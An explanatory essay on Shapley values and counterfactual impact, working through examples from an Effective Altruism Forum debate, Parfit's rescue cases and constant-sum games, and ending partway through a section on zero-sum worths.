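# Shapley Values When Agents' Goals Conflict

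## The question and how the Shapley value works

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group achieves among its members. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, published it in 1953. It is part of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can gain by acting together and how they might share it. Each member's share is the average amount by which the total rises when that member joins, taken over every order in which the group could have assembled one member at a time. Economists have used the rule to study how landowners and labourers might share a crop, and how trade goes when one side of a market outnumbers the other. More recently, some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, have used it to split credit for charitable results among the funders, charities and governments that produce them together.

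Members of a group often want different things, and it is not obvious that the Shapley value still makes sense when they do. This problem was raised in a short argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2023.

### The exchange between Manheim and jh

In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, David Manheim (2023) criticised charitable funders for measuring themselves by counterfactual impact, which is the value of what happens minus the value of what would have happened had they acted otherwise. By that measure, AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna each achieved next to nothing with their covid vaccines, since the world would have had the other two anyway. A doner who buys bed-nets, however, gets credit for a whole life saved, although somebody else distributed the nets, health officials collected the malaria data and the recipients used the nets. Manheim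 proposed using the Shapley value instead, which he called "indisputably correct" for scenarios with cooperation. In the comments, he described Shapley values as "a game theoretic solution to the multi-agent dilemma". The dilemma is that other people respond to what one does, so plans that ignore their responses go wrong.

A commenter, jh, replied that Shapley values are good, but only within the narrow limits in which they are well specified, "when all agents agree on the value that is being created". jh said that a general approach has to handle cooperative environments, adversarial ones, and everything in between, and called this approach counterfactual impact, properly assessed.

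Manheim replied the next morning with some irritation. He wrote that he did not think people should just use Shapley values, and that he had already accepted they are relevant only where goals allow cooperation. He objected that effective altruist organisations compete for attributable impact in exactly those cases. He also thought that jh had hidden the whole argument in the words "correctly assessed", because a correct assessment needs game theory. The two therefore disagreed less about the scope of the method than their tone suggests.

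Later that morning Manheim went further in a reply to another commenter, MichaelStJules, who had argued that the Shapley value can assign credit but can't guide decisions about which interventions to fund. "You're right that Shapley values are the wrong tool," Manheim answered, adding that he had edited the post to reflect this. He did not accept "just model counterfactuals better" as a useful alternative, since it amounts to telling people to get the right answer. His concession is about choosing actions and doesn't address jh's objection, which is about whether the value is well specified among people who disagree.

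### Players, coalitions and worths

Computing a Shapley value requires knowing the worth of every coalition of players. A player is a person or organisation that the analysis treats as a single decision-maker. A coalition is any subset of the players acting together, and the full set, written N, is the grand coalition. Each coalition S has a worth, v(S), a number measuring how much S can achieve. The empty coalition has worth 0. Together, the worths make up the characteristic function, v. The number of worths to fill in, excluding the empty coalition's, rises from seven with three players to 1,023 with ten.

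A single number per coalition is enough only if payoffs come in a unit, such as money, that players can pass to each other one for one. Game theorists call this assumption transferable utility. It lets the members of a coalition worth 60 split the 60 however they like.

A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in the coalition's worth when the player joins. If the alternative to taking part is staying out, a player's counterfactual impact is their marginal contribution to the coalition of all the other players, which is v(N) minus the worth of N without that player. In *Shapley values*, the post to which Manheim sent readers who did not know the method, Sempere (2019) writes counterfactual impact as the value of the world with the agent minus the value of the world without.

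### One example over all six orders

Take a funder F and two field teams, A and B. The teams can do nothing without money, and the funder can do nothing without a team. F and A together achieve 60, F and B together achieve 30, and all three achieve 90:

- v(FA) = 60, v(FB) = 30, v(FAB) = 90
- every other worth is 0

Three players can arrive in six orders, and in each order every player adds an amount, possibly zero, to the total of those already there. The units of that amount can stay open for now.

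| Order of arrival | F adds | A adds | B adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F, A, B | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| F, B, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| A, F, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, B, F | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| B, F, A | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| B, A, F | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 45 | 30 | 15 |

The Shapley values are 45 for F, 30 for A and 15 for B, which add up to the 90 that the three achieve together. The counterfactual impacts add up to 180, twice that total. F's impact is 90, because A and B achieve nothing without F. A's is 60, because F and B still achieve 30 without A. B's is 30, because F and A still achieve 60 without B.

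*The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, motivates the rule with a case in which the grand coalition is worth 1 and every smaller coalition is worth 0. Every member is essential, so each one's marginal contribution to the rest is 1. A total of 1 is not enough to give every member 1, so some system of weights is needed.

In the F, A, B example, simply halving each counterfactual impact gives the Shapley values of 45, 30 and 15. This happens to work because each of the two projects needs exactly two parties, so the sum of the counterfactual impacts counts every unit of value twice. Sempere gives a case where rescaling cannot help. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, and either would have done it without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of 0. The Shapley value gives each of them half, since whoever comes first in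 the order adds all of calculus and whoever comes second adds nothing.

Shapley values can differ from counterfactual impacts even when the counterfactual impacts add up to the total. In another of Sempere's cases, an organisation has one vacancy, and the person who fills it will produce 100. There are three equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. The organisation's counterfactual impact is 100 and each applicant's is 0, but the Shapley values are 75 for the organisation and 8.33 for each applicant. The organisation adds 100 unless it comes first, which it does in a quarter of the orders. In those orders, the first applicant to arrive adds the 100.

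### The formula

Listing orders becomes hopeless quickly (ten players have more than three and a half million of them), but many orders give the same marginal contribution, and one can group them. What matters for player i is only which players came before, not how they were arranged. If S is the set of players who came before i, and n is the number of players, then |S|! arrangements of the earlier players and (n − |S| − 1)! arrangements of the later ones lead to the same marginal contribution, out of n! orders in all. So the Shapley value of player i, written φᵢ(v), is

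φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i.

For F in the example, S can be empty (weight 1/3, contribution 0), A alone (weight 1/6, contribution 60), B alone (weight 1/6, contribution 30) or A and B together (weight 1/3, contribution 90). The weighted contributions add up to 0 + 10 + 5 + 30 = 45. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Shapley values*, by Covarrubias, arranges the same sum in a way that some people find easier to remember. Its formula averages what i adds to the coalitions of each possible size, then averages those results over the sizes. For F, the averages for sizes 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 45 and 90, and their average is again 45.

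Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the result as an unbiased measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The random order is only a method of calculation and does not describe how F, A and B actually arrived. The characteristic function does not record who came first.

### The axioms, and what uniqueness proves

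Shapley justified averaging over orders with equal weight by listing a few conditions that a rule for dividing the total ought to satisfy and proving that only this rule satisfies them. Textbooks now usually state four such conditions.

- Efficiency: the players' shares add up to v(N). The word has nothing to do with avoiding waste in the everyday sense.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same share.
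- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same players face two games, and one makes a combined game by adding up the worths coalition by coalition, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of his or her shares in the two.

Shapley's 1953 version had three conditions because it combined efficiency and the null-player condition into one. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* states the combined condition for any carrier, which is a set of players T such that nobody outside T ever affects a coalition's worth. The shares of the members of T must add up to v(T). Taking T to be all the players gives efficiency. If a player is null, the other players also form a carrier with the same worth as the whole group. Their shares therefore add up to the total, so the null player's share must be 0.

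Additivity is the most important condition in deriving the Shapley value, and its appeal is the least obvious. It requires that people who run two separate projects together divide the proceeds the same way whether they do the accounts for each project or for both at once. Sempere explains additivity as "order indifference", the idea that it makes no difference whether a donor gives before or after somebody else. That is a different property, because v does not record any order, so any rule that starts from v ignores order whether or not it is additive.

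Airiau's *The Shapley Value* proves uniqueness using unanimity games, in which a coalition achieves a fixed amount if it contains every player in some set T and nothing otherwise. Players outside T contribute nothing, so the null-player axiom gives them 0. Players inside T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares by symmetry, and those shares add up to the fixed amount by efficiency. These three axioms therefore determine the shares in every unanimity game. Any characteristic function is a sum of unanimity games, some perhaps with negative amounts, so additivity determines the shares in all other games. For example, the game of F, A and B is the sum of one in which F and A are both necessary for 60 and one in which F and B are both necessary for 30. F gets half of each amount, 30 + 15 = 45, while A gets 30 and B gets 15.

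None of the axioms is idle. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* make the point for symmetry, additivity and the null-player condition (drop one and several rules satisfy what remains), and it holds for efficiency too. It is instructive to see which rules get in:

- Without symmetry, one could fix an order once and for all and pay each player what he or she adds in it. With the order F, A, B, the funder gets 0 and the teams get 60 and 30.
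- Without the null-player condition, everyone could have an equal share, 30 each, and a bystander would collect as well.
- Without additivity, one could divide the total in proportion to counterfactual impacts, with some fallback for games in which these add up to nothing. In the example this happens to agree with the Shapley value; in general it does not.
- Without efficiency, one could give everyone their counterfactual impact.

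The last case is relevant to the argument between Manheim and jh. Counterfactual impact, meaning what the group would lose if a player stayed out, satisfies symmetry, additivity and the null-player condition. It differs from the Shapley value only in that the shares don't have to add up to the total. They must add up when someone is dividing money, but this requirement is much less natural when someone is deciding where to give next. MichaelStJules's objection to using the Shapley value to choose actions starts from this point.

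Young's *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* derives the Shapley value without additivity or the null-player condition, using a monotonicity condition instead. If the game changes so that a player adds at least as much as before to every coalition, the player's share must not fall. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with efficiency and symmetry. Two rather different sets of conditions therefore lead to the same rule, which is decent evidence that the rule is not an artefact of one odd axiom.

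All of these results, however, are about functions that take a characteristic function v as input and return a list of shares. Given v, only one rule satisfies the axioms. The theorem does not cover where v comes from. If v is mistaken, or if half the players reject it, the formula still produces a division that satisfies all four axioms.

The list of players is an input too. In a footnote to the phrase "indisputably correct", Manheim concedes that the allocation is unique given a prior decision about, for instance, whether to credit groups or individuals. That decision can change the result a great deal. Sempere imagines an Indian state that vaccinates 3 million people and a charity whose reminders raise the figure to 3.5 million. If the state is one player, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If the state is counted as ten separate bodies, all of them necessary, the charity's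 value falls to about 45,000, even though everyone does exactly the same things.

### Three things that "agree" could mean

If the theorem applies only once v is given, then jh's condition that all agents "agree on the value that is being created" is presumably a condition on v. But jh could have meant any of at least three kinds of agreement, which are easy to confuse because all three hold in the standard charitable examples.

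F, A and B might all want the same thing, such as as many children vaccinated as possible, and the 90 might be 90 thousand children. The shares of 45, 30 and 15 are then credit, and nobody needs to be paid. Now suppose A comes to think that the project F and B run does as much harm as the other two think it does good. By F's count the three of them still achieve 90, but by A's count they achieve 60 − 30 = 30. Each can apply the formula to their own list of worths, and on A's list the Shapley values are 15 for F, 30 for A and −15 for B. So F says that B deserves credit for 15, and A says that B is to blame for 15. Both calculations are correct, but there is no single v that F and A would both accept.

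Money gives people who want different things a common unit. The first model in Shapley's 1967 paper has a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who own no land. The landlord does not work, and the money value of the crop depends on how many peasants do. The landlord's Shapley value is the average of the crop's value with no peasants, with one, with two and so on up to all of them, and the peasants share the rest equally. If one peasant can raise a crop worth 60 and two can raise a crop worth 90, the landlord gets (0 + 60 + 90)/3 = 50 and each peasant gets 20. The landlord and peasants share no goal, since each would like the whole crop, but its value can be divided among them because the crop sells for money and money can change hands.

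Shapley wrote that describing a coalition by one number implies that the players measure their utility on the same scale and can transfer it freely within the coalition. Without that condition, value theory gets harder both conceptually and computationally, though he thought that many economic situations meet it to a first approximation. Some situations outside economics do not. If A gains reputation from the work, or the advance of a cause that F doesn't care about, then "30 to A" is not an amount that anyone could hand over.

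**Agreed worths.** Players who share their goals, or who have money to pay each other with, may still disagree about what each coalition would achieve. This is a factual disagreement, but it is hard to settle. If the grand coalition forms, everybody can see that it achieved 90, but nobody sees what F and B would have achieved alone. If B's team believes that figure is 60 rather than 30, the Shapley values based on its belief are 50, 20 and 20. A's share drops from 30 to 20, even though all three players agree about what actually happened.

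Shapley defines the worth of a coalition S, written v(S), as how much S "can assuredly win, regardless of the other players' actions". This definition makes no difference in the example, because B cannot hinder F and A, but it makes a large difference when outsiders can harm a coalition. Shapley adds that players must lose almost nothing by making the worst threats against a coalition, or else the worths will be too pessimistic. For threats that involve a larger loss, he points to a modified characteristic function due to John Harsanyi. Two players could therefore know every relevant fact about a hostile situation and still assign different worths, because they disagree about how threats should affect them.

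It is unclear from the thread which of these jh meant. The contrast with adversarial environments suggests shared goals. But "well specified" fits a common unit or an agreed list of worths at least as well, since the formula needs a characteristic function, which requires both. The landlord and the peasants have both, even though their goals conflict over every bushel.

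## Credit for results and the choice of what to do

The Shapley value should work best among people who all want the same thing, because they agree on what counts as an achievement. Sempere's case for it is about such people, and so are most of the comments on Manheim's post. The Shapley value is a reasonable way for them to share credit, but it is often a worse guide to what each of them should do than counterfactual impact. Counterfactual impact also has a weakness when several people are deciding at once.

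### Double counting, and who came first

Sempere borrows an example from another forum user, rohinmshah. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both give to P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because P needs both gifts. If Alice funds Q and Bob funds R, each has a counterfactual impact of 10. Donors who each maximise counterfactual impact may therefore choose P, which does 15 units of good, over Q and R, which together do 20. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 if they fund P together and 10 if they fund Q and R, so donors who maximise Shapley value choose Q and R.

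The gap grows with the number of people. Sempere imagines twenty people who can either work together on a project worth 100, to which each is indispensable, or work alone on projects worth 10 each. Each person's counterfactual impact is 100 in the joint project and 10 alone, though working separately would produce 200 in total. Each person's Shapley value is 5 in the joint project and 10 alone.

Under counterfactual impact, people can also claim more credit by moving last. Alice can wait until Bob has paid his half of P, treat his payment as given and claim all 15 units. Her Shapley value is 7.5 whoever pays first. Counterfactual impact can also assign too little credit, as with Newton and Leibniz, who each get none for calculus because the other invented it too.

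The Shapley value is hard to object to as a way of assigning credit here, but the example of Newton and Leibniz shows that it can be a poor guide to action. Say that calculus is worth 100 and that either man could have spent the same years on a different discovery worth 10. Each man's share of the credit for calculus is 50, which is more than 10, so both work on calculus and the world gets 100. If one of them had switched, the world would have got 110. Counterfactual impact leads to the right choice here, because once Leibniz is working on calculus, Newton adds nothing by inventing it too, but adds 10 by working on the other discovery.

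A defender of the Shapley value could reply that the two men should be playing a larger game, in which they divide the topics between them. Either man alone is then worth 100, both together are worth 110, and each man's share is 55. This game better describes what they can achieve, but it doesn't help Newton choose a topic, because his share is 55 whether he or Leibniz gives up calculus.

Sempere claims that agents who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together maximise total value per dollar. In his informal proof, every dollar is an agent, and projects with a higher Shapley value per dollar "get funded first". Funding projects in sequence is already a form of coordination, which two mathematicians who don't write to each other lack.

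### Three vaccine teams

When the covid vaccine teams began, nobody knew which would succeed. Manheim supposes there are three teams, each with an independent 50% chance of success, and that one working vaccine is as good as three. The chance that a given team is the only one to succeed is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. Manheim adds the three chances to get 37.5% and objects that anyone who invested on that basis would undervalue the work.

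The 37.5% is the chance that exactly one team succeeds. The chance that at least one does is 1 − ⅛, or 87.5%. The 50-percentage-point difference comes from cases in which two or three teams succeed, so no single team was needed. The first team to arrive adds ½ to the chance of success, the second ¼ and the third ⅛, so each team's Shapley value is (½ + ¼ + ⅛)/3 = 7/24, or about 29%. The three shares add up to 87.5%.

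One commenter, Niki Kotsenko, thought the mistake was adding up marginal figures at all, which is like finding that the last unit of an input is worthless and concluding that the average unit is worthless too. Another, tobycrisford, defended the 12.5% as exactly the right number for a team that knows the other two will go ahead. If all three teams produce a vaccine, it can be true both that each team's work made no difference in hindsight and that starting it was the right decision.

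*What We Together Do* (1988), a draft paper by the philosopher Derek Parfit, makes the same separation with a case about miners trapped by rising water. They are equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B. Closing one gate saves ten of them if they are in A and none if they are in B, closing another does the reverse, and closing a third saves nine either way. The rescuers ought to close the third gate, although they know that one of the others would save more. Judging the vaccine teams by their impact in hindsight is like blaming the rescuers for not saving a tenth miner.

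Manheim answered that using the 12.5% figure can still lead every team to make the wrong choice. If a working vaccine is worth, say, three times what each team must spend, each team compares its cost with 12.5% of the prize and declines, so there is no vaccine. tobycrisford replied that this changes the problem. If the other two teams are also deciding whether to go ahead, a team can't assume that they will, and 12.5% is no longer its counterfactual impact. If neither of the others goes ahead, its counterfactual impact is 50%. It is hard to forecast what people will do when they are also trying to forecast what you will do. tobycrisford proposed that three teams with the same goal talk to each other.

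### A prize of 8 and a cost of 2

tobycrisford set the value of success at 8 and the cost of trying at 2 per team to show that the Shapley value would not work as an alternative.

| Teams that try | Chance of success | Expected prize | Cost | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The total is highest when one or two teams join. The first team to join adds 2, the second adds 0 and the third subtracts 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If each team joins whenever its Shapley value is positive, all three join and the total is 1 instead of 2. tobycrisford at first put the Shapley value above 2. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, supplied the correct calculation, (7/24 × 8) − 2, which didn't change the conclusion.

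Grilo replied that a positive Shapley value only means that joining beats doing nothing. Teams have other options, so they should look for the highest Shapley value per unit of cost, which for each team here is 7/6. Teams that follow this rule can still choose wrongly. The first team to join adds 2 per unit of cost, the second adds 1 and the third adds ½. If money spent elsewhere achieves between ½ and 7/6 per unit, all three teams go ahead when at least one should not. If it achieves between 7/6 and 2, all three stay out when one should go ahead. The symmetry axiom requires identical teams to have identical Shapley values, so no cut-off can select only one or two of them.

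The figure of 1/3 depends on every team in a coalition trying. A coalition whose members share a goal would surely tell superfluous members to stay idle, so its worth would be the most it can achieve by choosing which members work. A coalition of one, two or three teams is then worth 2, so v(N) = 2 and each team's share is 2/3. The shares now add up to the best available total, but they still don't show which teams should work. Whoever calculates v(N) = 2 must first work out how many teams should try.

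Counterfactual impact does not determine which teams should try either, if they cannot communicate. Each team wants to try if the others probably won't. If all three reason identically, the only consistent forecast is that each tries with a probability of about 59%, which makes trying and not trying equally good. The expected total is then about 1.66, which is better than 1 but worse than the 2 they could have had by talking. It falls short of 2 because all three try about one time in five and nobody tries about one time in fourteen.

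### Parfit's rescue missions

Both tobycrisford and the philosopher Toby Ord, in a comment on Sempere's first post, recommended the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" from Parfit (1984), *Reasons and Persons*. The chapter first criticizes what Parfit calls the Share-of-the-Total View, which holds that when several people produce a benefit together, each counts as producing an equal part of it.

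Parfit imagines a hundred trapped miners who can be saved if four people stand on a platform to raise a lift. Four others are ready to do it. You could join them as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. On the Share-of-the-Total View you should join, because your share of the hundred would be twenty, which is more than ten. But the four would have saved the miners without you, so the ten die needlessly. Parfit then changes the case so that only three others are available, you are needed as the fourth, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the hundred is now twenty-five, so on this view you should leave, and fifty more people die than if you had stayed.

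One can patch the view by subtracting whatever your joining takes from other people's shares and adding whatever it gives them. If you are the fifth rescuer, your share of twenty lives is offset by the five that each of the other four loses. If you are one of four rescuers who are all needed, your share of twenty-five grows by the seventy-five that you make possible for the others. The patched figures, 0 and 100, are the differences that joining makes to the number of miners saved. Parfit concludes that the act that benefits people most is the one whose consequence is that people are benefited most, which amounts to using counterfactual impact as a decision rule.

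Sempere returned to these cases in *Shapley Values II* (2020) and argued that the Shapley value handles them. He includes the lives you could save elsewhere in the worth of every coalition that contains you, which gives the right answer in both cases. In the fifth-rescuer case, with his inputs, your Shapley value is 28 if you go elsewhere and 26 if you join. Where all four are needed, it is 62.5 if you stay and 50 if you leave.

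The Shapley values pick the right action in both comparisons, but for a reason that gives little support to using them. Only the worth of the grand coalition changes in each comparison. It is 110 against 100 with five players, and 100 against 50 with four. That worth has a weight of 1/n in each player's Shapley value and all the other terms cancel, so the differences are 10/5 = 2 and 50/4 = 12.5. The calculation picks the action with the higher total because it compares the totals and divides the difference by the number of players.

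Sempere's treatment of a third case is odder. Five people stand on the platform when four would be enough. If all five see the emergency together, he gives each a fifth of the credit. If four are already there when the fifth joins them, he gives the four a quarter each and the latecomer nothing. The second split seems fair, but he has to leave the latecomer out of the game to get it, because the formula applied to five players gives everyone a fifth in either case. The formula ignores who came first, a property Sempere had praised in his earlier post.

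Dividing responsibility into shares has most appeal in cases of blame. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman makes a difference given what the other does. The Shapley value makes each responsible for half a death. Parfit held in 1984 that an act that harms no one can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Sempere was unsure what to think of the half-deaths. He asks how one would divide a bounty on the victim, and in that case an equal split looks obvious.

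People may want different things from a measure of credit. *Shapley Values II* lists five uses: coordinating, awarding, punishing, incentivising and attributing. Sempere acknowledges that the Shapley value is imperfect for the social ones. Suppose a project needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. Peter hears of it and phones Anna, who supplies all the money and all the hours. Now suppose Pamela makes the call instead, and supplies half the money and half the hours herself. Few people would give Peter and Pamela the same prize, but they have the same Shapley value, because in each case nothing happens without the call.

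### Decisions that are still live

In the comment, which Sempere quotes, Ord accepts that the Shapley value has advantages when people are making a decision together, but says that counterfactual impact looks better once the others have committed themselves. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P, Alice can add 15 units of good by completing it or 10 by funding something else. If she simply applied the Shapley value, she would credit herself with only 7.5 units for completing P, and would abandon it for the 10. Ord suggests treating settled choices as part of the environment and applying the Shapley value only to people whose decisions are still "live". A choice can count as settled even before it is made. If Alice knows that Bob will give to P for family reasons, she should give to P as well.

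Sempere objected that this rewards people for committing early. Bob can pledge his money to a favourite charity and so pull Alice's money away from a better one. If everyone knows that donors like Alice will adapt, they all have a reason to commit first. He traced the disagreement to decision theory, specifically to whether an agent should count only what her choice causes, or also how other people act because they can predict it.

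Manheim's objection was more practical. Funders give year after year, so hardly any of them decides last, and effective altruism has become big enough for other large funders to take its plans into account. He pointed to GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors and had asked whether its malaria funding would lead the Global Fund and other public funders to give less. Treating these funders' budgets as fixed, or as money to use before one's own, affects what they do later.

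Manheim's point about the funders is right, and it is a good reason not to call a decision settled too soon. But it does not favour the Shapley value over counterfactual impact. If Alice's giving to P this year teaches Bob to pledge early next year, a proper estimate of her counterfactual impact includes that effect. The same reply answers Sempere's objection, except for the part about predictions Alice cannot causally affect.

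### The sum of the shares, or one's own

MichaelStJules asked Manheim what a person who "maximises Shapley values" is supposed to maximise. If it is the sum of everyone's Shapley values, the efficiency axiom makes that sum equal to v(N), the total good done, so one can maximise the total without calculating Shapley values. If it is one's own Shapley value, the advice can be bad.

His example uses a bystander from Manheim's post, who pushes the paramedics aside to perform CPR and saves the patient but damages the patient's spine. If a full recovery is worth 100 and survival with the injury 60, then the bystander alone is worth 60, the paramedics alone 100, and the two together, with the pushing, 60. The bystander's Shapley value is half of 60 plus half of −40, which is 10, so he gets positive credit for making things worse by 40. His Shapley value would be 30 if he stood back, so comparing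 the two values would lead him to stand back, but once again the difference in the total determines which choice is better.

Manheim first answered that in genuine cooperation, maximising Shapley values is the best way to maximise the joint surplus, and that funders are not playing a single-player game. MichaelStJules agreed that it would be ideal if everyone maximised the total, but said that assuming they do when they don't does harm. For instance, a gift to a charity with little room for more money might lead its usual supporters to fund something useless instead. Manheim replied that the information needed to "just" maximise is mostly unavailable. That is true, but Shapley values need more information, since they require the worth of coalitions that never form.

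After conceding that the Shapley value was the wrong tool, Manheim blamed the problem on act-utilitarianism, the view that each person should perform whichever act has the best consequences. He thought it "fundamentally fails for cooperation" and cited Donald Regan, who had argued this in a 1980 book. Regan's standard case has the same structure as Alice and Bob's. If both fund P, each has made the best choice given the other's, but they could have done better together.

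Parfit took up Regan's case in 1988, in the paper where he withdrew his earlier appeal to what people together do. He grants that two people can each act rightly and produce the second-best outcome. But someone deciding what to do has to predict what the other person will do, and when one outcome is plainly the best, each will expect the other to aim for it. In the donors' case, if Alice thinks Bob equally likely to choose P or a project of his own, the expected total is 12.5 if she gives to P and 15 if she doesn't, so she shouldn't give to P. She should do so only if she is more than two-thirds sure that Bob will. Parfit admits that prediction sometimes fails, for example when two outcomes are equally good and neither stands out, but he argues that no other policy would do better on the whole.

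### Rewarding people by either measure

An organisation might still pay or praise people according to one of these measures, so it matters what they will do to get the reward. Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, study agents who each choose which projects to join and receive a share of what each project produces. In a pure Nash equilibrium, each agent makes a definite choice and none would gain by changing only their own. If each agent's reward is their marginal contribution, the plan with the highest total is always an equilibrium, but the rewards may not add up to that total. Shapley rewards always add up to the total produced and also guarantee an equilibrium, but that equilibrium may not be the plan with the highest total.

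Each reward rule has an advantage in one of the earlier examples. If Newton and Leibniz are rewarded by their Shapley shares, the only equilibrium is for both to work on calculus, but if they are rewarded by marginal contribution, they can divide the topics. With Alice and Bob, marginal contribution makes the good plan an equilibrium but leaves P as another, and Shapley rewards eliminate that second equilibrium. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) notes that designers of groups of learning agents also use marginal contribution as a reward, under the name "wonderful life utility".

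When a platform splits a fixed budget among contributors, payments proportional to Shapley values may leave no pure equilibrium. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) shows this for contributors who know their own costs and decide whether to join, where each new contributor adds less to a larger group than to a smaller one. Payments based on marginal contributions always have a pure equilibrium in this setting, provided that each contributor's cost is below the budget. If no single cost exceeds a tenth of the budget, the best group the platform could afford is worth at most about 2.1 times the group that joins in equilibrium under these payments. A similar bound also holds for Shapley payments when contributors learn by trial and error.

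Good incentives can also require unfair credit. If the two men split the credit for calculus, an academy would have to give Newton more than 50 for a discovery worth 10 to get him to work on that instead. *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012) summarises a similar result from Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren's model of scientific credit, in which a field may have to over-reward its key problems to get them solved. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu, 2023) shows that treating whoever makes the breakthrough differently from the rest can produce efficient effort in risky joint research, even if the researchers can't observe one another's work.

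### Counterfactual impact as the general approach

jh's proposal was to use counterfactual impact everywhere, properly assessed. The strongest evidence for it is that some well-known failures of counterfactual reasoning are failures to finish the calculation. In an example of Sempere's, saving a life takes four parties, each of which spends $5,000. The donor's counterfactual price for a life looks like $5,000, while the Shapley price is $20,000. But suppose the other three would otherwise have spent their $15,000 on work that saves a life for every $20,000. Then the donor's gift saves one life and costs three-quarters of another, so its counterfactual impact is a quarter of a life, the same as the Shapley value. If their money would have sat idle, the gift really does save a whole life. Charity Entrepreneurship, which sets up new charities, makes estimates of this kind for the outside money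 its charities raise, as MichaelStJules pointed out.

The approach also works without goodwill. Suppose someone funds a campaign that would win 100 votes unopposed, but she expects a rival to respond by winning back 70. She can estimate its impact at 30 votes. No one has to agree with her that the votes are worth having, and the rival can do the same calculation with his own values. The Shapley formula needs a single list of worths, so jh's criticism holds on this point. Manheim's complaint that "properly assessed" hides all the work also holds, because the campaigner has to forecast her rival's response. The example of the vaccine teams showed how awkward this becomes when everyone is forecasting everyone else.

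Counterfactual impact cannot be used to divide credit or rewards. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog post defending counterfactual reasoning, describes a debater who wins by two judges' votes to one. The debater and the two judges in the majority are each counterfactually responsible for the whole victory. That is fine if the question is whether a judge's vote mattered, but if the debater and those two judges had a prize of 90 to split, each would have a claim to all of it.

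## Opposed interests and what a coalition can guarantee

Shapley did not assume that players want the same thing, though jh's objection can be read as saying that his value works only when they do. *A value for n-person games* (1953) lists the assumptions it takes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose book founded game theory. They are that utility is "objective and transferable", that games are cooperative, and that a game's characteristic function represents it adequately. Players in a cooperative game can make binding agreements, but they may still want opposite outcomes.

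Von Neumann and Morgenstern developed the characteristic function to analyse conflict. Their 1944 book introduces it in a chapter on zero-sum games, according to the table of contents reproduced by the Mathematical Association of America. In a zero-sum game, whatever some players win, the others lose. A constant-sum game is the same, except that the players' payoffs can add up to any fixed total, such as a sum of money they compete for.

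### From actions to worths

Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from a strategic game, which specifies the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff to each from every combination of actions. To find v(S), they treat the members of S as one player and everybody else as a single opponent who wants only to keep S's total payoff down. The worth v(S) is the largest total that S can be sure of, on average, whatever this opponent does:

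v(S) = max over x of [ min over y of Σ gᵢ(x, y) ]

Here x is a joint plan for S, y is a joint plan for the outsiders, gᵢ is player i's payoff, and the sum runs over the members of S. Either side may randomize its plan, for example by tossing a coin.

Any total that a coalition can guarantee against united outsiders is also guaranteed when they act separately, because outsiders acting together can do anything they could do separately and possibly more. Two coalitions with no members in common can guarantee at least as much by merging as the sum of what each can guarantee alone, because the merged coalition can carry out both of their plans.

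The assumption that everyone outside S will try to harm it is more reasonable in a constant-sum game than in other games. The outsiders get every unit that S fails to get, so they harm S just by doing well for themselves.

### Two stallholders

Ann and Ben each sell food, either at the beach or in the town square. Customers spend a total of 100 a day at the two stalls, and each seller picks a place each morning without knowing where the other will go. Ben sells cheap copies of Ann's dishes, so he wants to be near her and she wants to be away from him. The table gives their takings, with Ann's first.

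| | Ben at the beach | Ben in the square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann at the beach | 30, 70 | 90, 10 |
| Ann in the square | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

If Ann always goes to the square, Ben can follow her there and hold her to 50. If she instead goes to the beach at random one day in four, she averages 60 whatever Ben does. She gets ¼ × 30 + ¾ × 70 = 60 if he is at the beach, and ¼ × 90 + ¾ × 50 = 60 if he is in the square. Ben can hold her to 60 by tossing a fair coin to choose where to go, since she then averages 60 in either place. So Ann can guarantee herself 60 on average and Ben can guarantee himself 40, which add up to the full 100.

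By the minmax theorem, in every two-player constant-sum game with a finite number of actions, the most that one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold them. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, dates von Neumann's first proof to 1928 and notes that his proof in the 1944 book is completely different.

The worths are therefore 60 for Ann, 40 for Ben and 100 for the two together. Ann adds 60 if she arrives first and 100 − 40 = 60 if she arrives second, so her Shapley value is 60 and Ben's is 40. More generally, if the total is always c and player 1 can guarantee g, then player 2 can guarantee c − g, and player 1's Shapley value is ½g + ½[c − (c − g)] = g.

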